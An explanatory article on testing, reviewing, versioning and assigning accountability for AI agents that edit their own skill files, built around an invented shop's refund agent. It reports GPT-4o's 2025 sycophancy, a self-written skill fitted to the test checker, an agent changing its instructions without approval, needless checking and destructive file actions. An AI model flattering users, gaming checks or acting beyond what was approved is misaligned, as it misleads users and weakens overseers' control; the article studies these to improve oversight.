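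Only two of the 125 failures came from a skill that didn't apply to the task. In 86, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required part wrong, leave it out or spend too long on preparation. One agent calculated net exports as a plain ratio when the task asked for a percentage, so every value was a hundred times too small. The refund patch is the same kind of error, and a relevance check wouldn't catch it. A test that records only passes and failures would also miss all 182 cases of extra effort, so a team should record tokens and time as well. In 67 of these cases, the extra effort went into needless checking.

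*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement of whether skills help. It covers 87 tasks, each run three times with and three times without expert-written skills, in 18 combinations of model and agent software. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Scores fell on 13 tasks, but even the largest fall, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs out of 54 and could easily be chance. Dong and colleagues quote 16 falls among 84 tasks from an older version, but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that some of the tasks have changed since, so the two counts don't show a trend.

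The average gain is probably higher than a typical skill would bring, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the skills came from the top quarter by quality. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) objects that nearly all the evidence for skills comes from tests with a hand-picked skill and an agent that has no memory of earlier work. A deployed agent has to choose from whatever skills are installed.

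Skills that agents wrote for themselves did much worse. In three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had one agent session write skills for a task and a fresh session use them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The agents writing the skills were told not to solve the task first, whereas Hermes Agent saves a method after using it. An audit of selected traces found that the second session often did not open the skill, and that writing skills sometimes used up effort needed for the task.

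Two of the audited cases show how a test can give misleading results. In one, a self-written skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimeters, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of a thousand. Ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimeter reading too. In the other, which was the clearest success, the skill listed the exact items the checker tested for, because the agent had written it in the environment used for the test. Such a skill gets full marks on that task but may be useless on the next, so whoever writes a skill must not have access to the test.

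### Skills that carry their own test

A skill can specify correct behavior, so that later traces can show when the skill is wrong. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats each skill as a contract with four parts: its purpose, its procedure, a rubric and a version number. The rubric lists when the skill applies and what should appear in the trace of an agent that follows it. Each criterion has a weight. A trace passes if it earns at least 70% of the total weight and violates no hard criterion.

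The system then compares the rubric's grade with the outcome of the task. The rubric may be too lenient if a trace passes but the task fails, and too strict if a trace fails but the task succeeds. A model proposes a revision, and the system grades stored traces with both the old and the new rubric. The new rubric must not produce more grades that conflict with the outcomes, wrongly fail more of the successful traces, or have lower average accuracy across successes and failures. This requires no new runs of the agent, so it takes far less compute than a held-out test.

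On ALFWorld, Skill-V accepted ten revisions with this check and reached 95.3% success. Without the check it accepted 46, nine of which made at least one measure worse, and reached 75.0%. The check can't be credited with the whole 20-point difference, because the agent's model was training while the library changed. With the trained model frozen, success was 78.6% without skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the final one. The changes to the library therefore raised that model's success rate by about six points.

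For the refund skill, a hard criterion might be that the reason code matches what the customer said. Monday's traces would fail it, since the agent filed a broken kettle under "other". But if the shop records a success whenever the provider pays, those traces look like successes that the rubric wrongly failed, and Skill-V would count them as evidence that the criterion is too strict. Replaying traces also can't show how an agent will behave after reading new wording, because the traces were recorded with the old wording.

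### Which tests fit every edit

The tests differ most in how many new task runs they need.

| Test | Work for each edit | What it can catch | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Almost none | Broken or incomplete files | Every edit |
| Trained selector | 24 milliseconds, after costly preparation | Wording typical of poor skills | Every edit, in products with thousands of them |
| Stored traces and a rubric | Grading only | Criteria that contradict past outcomes | Every edit |
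| Short test on marked tasks | About 20 runs | Serious damage | Every edit to a shared skill |
| Paired comparison | 160 to 800 tasks with both versions | Differences of about five points | Every batch |
| New tasks, changed conditions and older abilities | Newly marked tasks | Overfitting and forgetting | Every few batches |

A short test can't confirm a small improvement, but it can usually detect large harm. If an edit breaks one in five of the tasks the agent normally solves, a test on 20 of those tasks will show at least one failure 99% of the time. If it breaks one in twenty, the chance is 64%.

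A paired comparison takes so many runs that it is better done once per batch than once per edit. Suppose the shop makes five edits a week and the old and new versions differ on 20% of tasks, so each comparison needs 320 tasks. Testing the edits one after another takes 1,920 runs, even if the shop runs each of the six versions only once per task. Testing them together takes 640, because the shop runs only two versions. The shop handles about 700 refunds a week, so separate tests would mean nearly three times as many simulated refunds as real ones.

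Detecting Monday's harmful edit doesn't require such a large test. In the invented results for the shop, the instruction about "other" cut the number of correctly coded refunds from 37 to 9 out of 60. Testing the edit on 20 of those refunds would almost certainly have revealed the problem before the next customer arrived, provided a colleague had already marked the right codes.

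## What a human reviewer can see and what review misses

A test catches only the mistakes someone thought to check for. The shop's 60 marked refunds would reveal a wrong reason code but not a refund of the wrong amount. A person reading the proposed edit might notice the second problem, given the right information and enough time.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs four things to judge an edit. The first is a comparison of the old and new text. The second is the traces that prompted the edit, which show whether the fault was real and how often it occurred. The third is test results showing what the agent does with the new text, and the fourth is a list of the tasks and users the edit will reach, which shows how much damage a mistake could do.

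Much of what human reviewers comment on isn't visible in the changed lines. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 GitHub pull requests that changed instruction files for coding agents, such as SKILL.md, and sorted the reviewers' concerns into 16 kinds. The most common concern, in 24.6% of human comments, was that something the agent needed was missing. In another 7.8% of comments, reviewers corrected a false statement about the project, and in 3.9% they questioned whether the rule should exist. To notice a missing rule, a reviewer has to know the work well or see a trace in which the agent needed the rule.

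Only 27.6% of the pull requests drew a comment that assessed the instruction file. In about a third, reviewers commented only on other parts of the change, which is easy to do when 69% of the pull requests also altered other files, usually code. Reviewers may have read the instructions without commenting on them. But the sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share of all instruction-file changes that drew such an assessment is probably lower.

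Yang and colleagues also gave three coding agents the full repositories and asked for reviews. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised, not counting any other valid points they made. This fits the poor results of EvoGuard's untrained judges.

### Many small diffs or one bundle

An approval gate on live edits and a weekly release give the reviewer different material.

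| What the reviewer needs | One live edit at a gate | A weekly release |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the old text | A few lines | All the week's changes, perhaps in several files |
| Evidence | Usually one conversation | Failure counts and examples from many conversations |
| Test results | A short test at best | Both versions compared on held-out tasks |
| Tasks and users affected | The reviewer has to work this out each time | The team can list them once for the whole release |

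The advantage of a live edit is its small size. A reviewer can fully understand one changed sentence, and if the agent gets worse afterwards, there is only one change to suspect. But the request may arrive while the reviewer is busy with other work, with little beyond the edit itself. Hermes Agent's review commands, for example, show a summary and a diff. A reviewer who approves two edits on different days may also never notice that they conflict.

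Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that people examine larger proposals more critically. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. The comparison is loose, because most single commands are harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Reviewers also tire as proposals accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the share who blocked a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

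### An edit that reads well and pays the wrong amount

Suppose a customer of the online shop returns a kettle that cost 32 euros in a sale, and the refund agent pays back the list price of 40. The agent or a batch job then proposes an extra line for the refund skill:

```diff
 2. Call issue_refund with order_id, amount and reason_code.
+   Before the call, check that the amount matches what the customer paid.
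```

The line is short and easy to approve. A reviewer will probably take it to refer to what the customer paid for the returned item. But the order record's total_paid field covers the whole order, so an agent that compares its refund with this field will wrongly change the refund on every partial return.

| Return | Correct refund (euros) | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle bought in a sale | 32 | 40 | 32 |
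| All three shirts from an order, 20 euros each | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One of the three shirts | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The edit would look correct to a reviewer who checked the trace that prompted it, since the new line fixes that case. It would also pass the shop's held-out test, which doesn't check amounts. To see the fault, the reviewer must either know what total_paid contains or look at what the agent does. The shop could replay last week's refunds in its test payment system with both versions and show the reviewer every refund whose amount changed. The reviewer wouldn't need expertise to notice shirts refunded at three times their price.

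Even a rule with only one possible meaning changes behavior unevenly. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took rules that maintainers had added to real skills and gave models requests for which each rule mattered. Across 16 open models, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from 25% with the old skill to 66% with the new one. The true figure for the new skill was probably higher, because the automatic check missed some answers that followed the rule using different wording. The gain shrank in longer contexts, to roughly two fifths of its size with about 40,000 tokens of other material.

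The researchers then let agents carry out tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of runs with the old skill and 81% with the new one. But on the 36 tasks that had an automatic check of the result, its success rate rose only from 67% to 69%. Six models also used a new rule's command or file path 2 to 6 percentage points more often on requests that didn't need the rule. Most of the models were small, and all ran without extended reasoning, so current agents may well follow instructions more reliably, which would make a good rule more useful and the line about total_paid more harmful.

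### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Large companies have run far more checks than the shop could run and still released changes they had to withdraw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update changed the model's weights, so it is evidence about release checks in general but only weak evidence about edits to skills.

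OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was therefore the quickest remedy available, even though the fault was in the weights. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

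The update had looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the basis of their impressions despite the good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

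OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A reviewer who approves each change separately can't see such an effect. Catching it required testing the changes together and measuring sycophancy.

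Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and committed to blocking launches over behavior or personality problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

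The second case comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, which traces a month of complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes. All three were to the scaffold, so this case is closer to skill editing.

| Change | Took effect | Reversed or fixed | Days | What the checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
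| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | No loss of quality in several weeks of testing |

The first change was a deliberate compromise that users turned out not to want. The second had a bug. The program should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but it kept doing so on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, along with the other repositories needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

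The third change most resembles the shop's edit. Anthropic told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic wanted to make a wordy new model more concise, and anyone reading the instruction would understand that. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent worse at coding. Anthropic discovered this only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models.

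A drop that small is hard to detect. If it means three percentage points and the agent succeeds about half the time, the drop would equal two standard errors at about 2,200 tasks per version, assuming independent runs. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce this to about 440 if their results differed on 10% of the tasks. No reviewer could see the drop by reading the sentence or trying the agent for an afternoon.

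The three changes were also hard to tell apart because each affected a different share of users on a different schedule. Together they looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Live self-modification would make such problems harder to diagnose, because every user's agent could have its own changes on its own schedule. Users' records helped reveal problems that internal checks had missed. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing right away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms it describes largely match hers.

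Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every model for each change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will test changes that might make the agent less capable for a trial period and release them gradually. More employees will use the public version of Claude Code, since many had been using a different one. New tools are meant to make prompt changes easier to review.

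### Turning review comments into rules

A reviewer can also start by reviewing the agent's work and then use what they find to edit its instructions. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe such a loop at Microsoft, where coding agents worked on a platform of more than 35 services. An agent went through a checklist before handing over code, and a person then reviewed the code. If the programmer accepted a reviewer's comment and thought the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere, the comment became a rule in a shared, version-controlled instruction file, which every agent loaded in its next session.

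One rule, for example, requires the agent to add each new internal web client to a security allowlist. The entry for this rule records its scope, the reason for it, the date and the review comment that prompted it. The date and comment, which a Hermes skill would not include, help a later reader decide whether the rule still applies.

Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, the file grew from 5 behavioral rules to 18. Seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, four from the agents' own analysis and three from failures in production. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found that none recurred across 74 "session-exposures" after the relevant rule was in place.

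That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because it adds up the later sessions for each of the nine mistakes. One session can therefore count nine times, whether or not the agent had any occasion to make the mistakes. No single mistake had more than ten later sessions, and a mistake that recurred in a quarter of all sessions would still have about a 6% chance of not appearing in ten. There was also no control group without the rules. The researchers report that review comments shifted from mechanical errors toward design. Only 14% of the comments in 36 reviews concerned mechanical errors or style, but the researchers give no earlier figure for comparison.

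The review of the rules is also hard to assess. Changes to the shared file are supposed to go through pull requests, but the file had only two committed revisions during the study and otherwise grew in a local copy. The team found one contradiction, during a code review. The first rule told agents to dispose of every object of a certain type after use, but the eighth forbade this for some web clients, so the team narrowed the first rule. With 18 rules, people can still find such conflicts by reading. However, the framework rarely removes rules, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty warn that an incorrect rule would amplify errors because every agent loads it as an authority.

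### Reviewing after the fact

In all these methods, a person reviews a proposed edit before it goes into general use. The alternative is to let edits take effect without waiting for review, notify someone, make the edits easy to undo, and check a sample of the results. The reviewer then judges what the agent did with the new text instead of guessing its effect from the wording.

Experienced users already rely less on approving an agent's actions in advance and more on interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by many companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared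 to be irreversible, and reviewing every action in advance is hard to justify if almost all of them can be undone.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and saves snapshots along the way. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

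The objection is that some actions can't be undone. Among public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss, and a leaked password can't be made secret again. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents cause such harm. The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is also limited evidence, because a Claude model classified the calls and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Even at that rate, the sample contained about 8,000 irreversible actions.

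The text of a self-edit is always easy to restore, but its effects may not be easy to undo. One bad line in the refund skill can cause dozens of overpayments before anyone reads the notice. Restoring the old line prevents further overpayments, but the shop has to write to its customers and ask for the earlier ones back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for stronger evidence and independent review beforehand when an action is harder to repair. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, proposes that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

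Sampling doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the line about total_paid makes ten of the shop's hundred daily refunds too large. A colleague who reads ten random refunds each evening has a 67% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones on the first day, and reading twenty raises this to 90%. By then the shop has already overpaid ten customers. If only one refund a day is wrong, reading ten gives a 10% chance of seeing it. Checking partial returns with unusually large refunds first would work better, but the colleague would already have to suspect the amounts.

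Evidence from Wikipedia suggests that prior review may stifle contributions less than its critics fear. Several language editions adopted a system that holds some edits until an established editor has checked them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) compared 17 editions and found that the system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of public view. Its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most, although it may have discouraged people without accounts. A refund agent won't propose fewer edits because they are held for review, but customers whose refunds are failing have to wait longer for a fix, a harm with no close equivalent in an encyclopedia.

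The shop could also apply the edit immediately and delay only its consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a recovery tool called Cordon, which holds outgoing actions in a staging area and validates them before release. None of the recovery tools it covers can remove the need to sort out effects that have already reached an outside service, so the check has to happen before the payment leaves. If the shop held refunds made under a new instruction until the evening, a colleague could first compare the amounts with the returned items. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since refunds often take days to arrive anyway.

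## Knowing which version of the agent acted

The shop can hold back the refunds its agent makes under a new instruction only if it knows which refunds those are. It may also need to know days later which version of the instruction the agent followed for a particular refund. Suppose a customer returns a broken kettle on Monday and complains on Friday that the receipt gives the reason for the return as "other". If the agent has reworded its refund skill several times since Monday, the shop can't use the current file to explain the receipt.

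### What an agent's state includes

An agent's state is everything that shapes how it is likely to act on a task: the model, the scaffold and the task input. Different people and programs change different parts of the scaffold, so it helps to record the parts separately.

| Part of the state | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and sampling settings | The provider changes what runs under the same name |
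| Code and prompts | Software version and full system prompt | An automatic update |
| Skills | Exact text of each skill the agent loaded | A self-edit |
| Memory | Entries that reached the model | A note saved in another conversation |
| Tools | Descriptions, versions and results | An outside company changes its rules |
| Task input | Messages, files and the time | The order database moves on |

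*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, an auditing tool that records most of this. Before each model call, it saves the complete text sent to the model, and it logs every tool call, memory entry and changed file. It saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the two can differ. TRACE also stops the agent from picking up skills and instruction files that happen to be on the researcher's computer, which are easy to forget when repeating a run elsewhere.

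### The same state can give a different result

Restoring the state doesn't guarantee the same output. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six older models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the values passed to the tools. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Most of the differences in values were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, but a difference in the refund agent's reason code, which is also a value passed to a tool, can matter.

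Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, at which the model chooses its words partly at random. Results can still vary at temperature zero, even though that setting should remove the randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them, depending on the run. Small rounding differences arise when servers split up the computation or group requests together. These can change a word early on, which can lead the agent to a different solution.

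A company that rents its model has even less control. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six combinations of agent and model, with Hermes Agent among the agents. They fixed the agent software and model name, then ran each combination 52 times on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than average scores did between combinations. Some of that variation may have come from the model provider, which could change the build or routing behind the name at any time. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats rerunning an agent as a new experiment, not a reproduction.

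The shop doesn't need to rerun anything to learn what the agent did on Monday, because the trace already contains that. A rerun serves to test why. Suppose the restored version chooses "other" for the kettle in 30% of attempts. One clean rerun would then mean little, but nine reruns would show the mistake at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%.

If the mistake occurs in 5% of attempts, the shop needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It should also run the previous version of the skill equally often, since the agent may have chosen "other" before the edit too. These reruns need Monday's order data and a test version of the payment system. TRACE can supply fixed tool results, but a recorded result doesn't help if the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time.

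### One version or a thousand

Suppose a company runs 1,000 installations of an agent. With weekly releases, they all share one version of the agent's text. If each installation instead edits its own text twice a week, there may be 1,000 different versions in use after the first week.

| | Weekly releases | Two self-edits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in service after one week | 1 | Up to 1,000 |
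| New versions in a year | 52 | Up to 104,000 |
| Tasks per version | 140,000 | 70 |
| Difference in success rate equal to two standard errors | 0.4 points | 17 points |

The last row applies the earlier formula for comparing two versions, with success rates near 50%. Each self-edited version runs so few tasks that the company's own records could reveal only a very large change in quality. Zhang's AgentDevel avoids this problem by keeping a single line of official versions.

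The count of 1,000 is an upper limit and exaggerates the practical problem, because an edit to the exchange skill doesn't affect a task that loads only the refund skill. A thousand installations might have a thousand different skill libraries but only forty different refund skills, and the company could then pool refund results from installations with the same refund file. But agents that learn the same lesson will often word it differently, so many files will differ only in wording.

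Bugs are harder to trace and fix when agents edit themselves. If thirty customers complain about release 14, the developers can install that release and look for one cause. With self-editing agents, the thirty complaints may involve thirty different versions of the agent's files. The developers need each user's files as they were at the time of the mistake, and correcting one installation doesn't correct the others.

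Comparisons between users also become harder to interpret. Hagar asked six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results the same and changing only the agent's memory of the user. One sentence saying that the user likes to read a certain publisher put that publisher among the first three cited sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of 100. A note about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect. Two people can therefore ask the same agent the same question and get different sources because of one line that neither may remember, while many other differences in memory don't matter.

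An evaluation before deployment describes the text that the agent had during the test. In the example, no installation still has that text at the end of the first week. Hagar's results show how much a score can change. Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 24% of its answers without any memory, and in 54% with a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. A test with an empty memory would have measured only the lower rate. The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited such articles slightly less often with the note, and the three OpenAI models never cited them.

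### Freezing the text for a session or a turn

A company can let its agents edit themselves but limit when the edits take effect. If an agent's skills and memory stay fixed for a whole session, one label is enough to identify the text it used throughout.

Hermes Agent handles memory roughly this way, since a new note normally reaches the model only in the next session. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the purpose is speed, because the model provider can reuse its earlier processing of an unchanged prompt. But the notes in the prompt are an incomplete record of what the agent saw, because it also sees the current notes whenever it calls the memory tool.

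OpenClaw's earlier page *Chat and CLI authoring* states that a running session keeps its original skills and that only new sessions load a repaired one. Under the current rules in *Skill Workshop*, the agent keeps its list of skills for only one turn, meaning its work on one user message, and the next turn of the same session can load the change. An agent that reads the skill file directly can get the new text even within a turn. A session number therefore no longer identifies which version of the agent acted, and a turn number doesn't always identify it either.

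### Stamping each trace and saving each version

It is safer to identify the text at the moment the model receives it. A content hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, can do this. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and two different files practically never share one. To identify a whole skill library, a program can list every file name with its hash and then hash the list.

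For Monday's kettle, a stamped trace might begin like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```text
Task          Refund for a broken kettle, Monday 09:15
Model         requested: model-a, reported: model-a-0914
Software      agent 3.2, system prompt 51d0...
Refund skill  9f3c..., replaced 2be7... at 09:10
Memory        three entries, a47e...
Refund tool   description c80b...
```

A hash identifies a text but doesn't contain it, so the shop also has to save every version. This takes little space. If each of the year's 104,000 versions in the example is an 8-kilobyte file, together they take up about 0.8 gigabytes. Full traces are much larger, since an agent can read many pages during a single task.

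Versions and traces also need to be linked. The research framework in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) links each trace to the skill version that produced it and each new version to its parent, and it records promotions and rollbacks. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a skill service from the company Zep, treats a skill version and each use of it as separate records. It also requires every claim in a skill to be traceable to its evidence. Such complete records are still unusual. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found few formats that cover tool calls, memory reads and writes, and changes to outside systems together.

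*FilingLoop* shows how to track versions when an agent keeps learning. One agent looks for gaps in a company's draft filing, and another answers the comments and revises the text. Each has its own skill file, which stays fixed for a batch of up to 16 tasks, all from different companies. Once the scores are final, an editing model reads the feedback and may rewrite either skill for later tasks. The batch record links the tasks, a hash of the skills, the scores and the skills for the next batch. Separate manifests list the model, its settings and the software versions. If the program stops halfway, it resumes from these records, so it never writes a second update from the same batch.

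With these records, a reader can trace a lesson from its origin to its use. In an early run, an agent left contradictory statements about the trading of a company's shares in different parts of a filing. The editing model then gave the agent that revises filings a rule to search the whole draft for conflicting statements. In a later batch, the reviewing agent pointed out a contradiction about accounting standards in another company's filing, and the revising agent, which now had this rule, corrected it.

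Over the main run of 380 tasks, the learning agents met 28.0% of the reviewers' requirements, compared with 24.3% for agents whose skills never changed. The agents could evidently still learn with batches of 16. The experiment had no version that updated after every task, so it doesn't show how much the freezing reduced performance. Repeating the experiment requires keeping the companies in the same order, because each skill file depends on all the batches before it. A business can't serve its customers again in their original order, which is another reason to save the text of the skill files.

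Version numbers can do the same job as hashes if they cover everything that changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, gave their image-generation agent a new harness version number whenever its skill library changed, and recorded that number and the image model's version with each call. But while learning, the agent could also consult a pool of short lessons that could change after every eight tasks, and the version number didn't cover this pool. To get data from a single version, the researchers switched off the pool, froze the library and ran the tasks again. The shop can't rerun real refunds, so its version label would have to cover memory from the start.

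### How long products keep the record

For each change, Hermes Agent's ledger also records who made it, the hashes of the affected files and, when available, the session that triggered it. The ledger stores identical file contents only once. Nous Research limits it to 5 megabytes by default. When compression isn't enough, Hermes drops the oldest entries and then deletes stored text that no remaining entry needs. An operator can remove the limit or turn the ledger off. The ledger never blocks a write, so a change goes through even if Hermes fails to record it, leaving a gap in the history. Hermes also takes automatic snapshots of the whole library, but it keeps only two, so they don't fill such gaps for long.

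OpenClaw saves the old text before every change but keeps only the newest 10 versions of each skill. If a shop's agent edits its refund skill twice a week, the shop loses the old text after about five weeks. The list of changes holds 500 entries per agent, which covers almost five years at that rate. When a customer disputes a refund from two months ago, the shop may therefore be able to see who changed the skill, when and why, but not what the skill told the agent to do. Restoring an earlier version also uses up one of the ten places. OpenClaw lists no setting that raises either limit, but a plugin can react to each change and could copy the text to the shop's own archive.

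### What traceable live editing requires

The shop can make live edits traceable without waiting for weekly releases, but the system has to save the new text and its log entry first, and let the agent load the text only if both saves succeed. This reverses the Hermes rule. If the disk fills up, the agent stops learning but can keep paying refunds with its old instructions.

The archive also has to be stored where the agent can't write to it. *NovaFabric* points out that a log is poor evidence if anyone can edit it, and Hermes keeps its ledger inside the skills folder. The shop should keep the saved versions for as long as a customer can dispute a refund, or longer if the law requires it.

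Each entry in the version history should name the traces that led to the edit and any test or approval it went through, because a complete history can consist entirely of bad edits. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes this point about a business system whose prompt records include a cryptographic identifier, an approval and a deployment time. These records don't show whether anyone checked that each change worked.

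With these records, the shop can answer Friday's complaint in a few minutes. It gets the hash of the refund skill from the kettle's trace, uses it to find the text that mentions "other" in the archive, and sees in the log that Monday's first refund prompted the edit. It can then search for the same hash to find every other refund the agent made with that text, so a colleague can correct those codes too.

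## Who answers for a change the agent made

The shop can trace a kettle's reason code to one edit, made on Monday at 9:10, which the log attributes to the agent. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of accountability that requires more than tracing an action to its source. Someone must also explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't compensate a customer, pay a fine or lose its job, so the shop has to look for the people and organizations behind the edit.

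### The parties behind one edit

| Party | What it decides | Its part in Monday's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in general | The model turned a single case into a rule |
| Agent vendor | How self-editing works and which settings are on by default | The agent could change a skill without approval |
| Organization running the agent | Which tools, skills and settings the agent has | The shop let the agent edit instructions for paying out money, and nobody checked the codes |
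| User whose request prompted the edit | What to ask for | The customer wanted a refund and knew nothing about the skill |
| Person who approved the edit | Whether this edit takes effect | Nobody, because the approval gate was off |

The shop bears the most responsibility because it chose to let the agent handle refunds, can read and undo the edit, and has a contract with the customer. The model developer is the furthest removed, since it sees neither the skill nor the refund. The vendor's responsibility depends largely on its defaults and how clearly it explains them. The customer is not to blame in this case, but someone who runs Hermes Agent at home is both the user and the operator.

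Real products can involve more parties, such as the plugin authors and intermediary platforms that Nguyen and colleagues also count for OpenClaw. A license that disclaims liability connects all of OpenClaw's parties. Such a license may settle a dispute between the shop and its supplier, but the shop's customers never agreed to it.

### A decision or a setting

| Question | Friday's release | Monday's live edit |
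|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | A model in the batch job | The agent |
| Who let it take effect? | A named colleague | Nobody decided on this edit |
| What did that person know? | The test results, the rejected alternative and one new fault | – |
| What can the shop ask? | Why the colleague accepted the fault | Why someone left self-editing on |

Others may disagree with the colleague's decision to release version 14 despite its known fault, but they know who made that decision and why.

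For the live edit, the nearest human decision is a setting that someone may have chosen months earlier. With Hermes's default settings, no one may have made even that choice. Whoever installed the agent can explain why it was allowed to edit skills, but not why the refund skill mentions "other". One researcher interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues raised the same problem, asking whether a developer who only sets the initial parameters is still accountable after the system has learned in production for six months.

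The developer can at least answer for the limits on that learning. A shop that wants live edits could make a named colleague responsible for choosing which skills the agent may edit, which test each edit must pass and how many refunds someone reads every evening. The colleague would renew those choices every few months. If a bad edit got through, the shop could ask this person whether the limits were reasonable.

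A release doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. If five people sign it, each may assume another checked the refund amounts. Nguyen and colleagues call this diffusion within an organization, and it is one reason to give the final decision to one person.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

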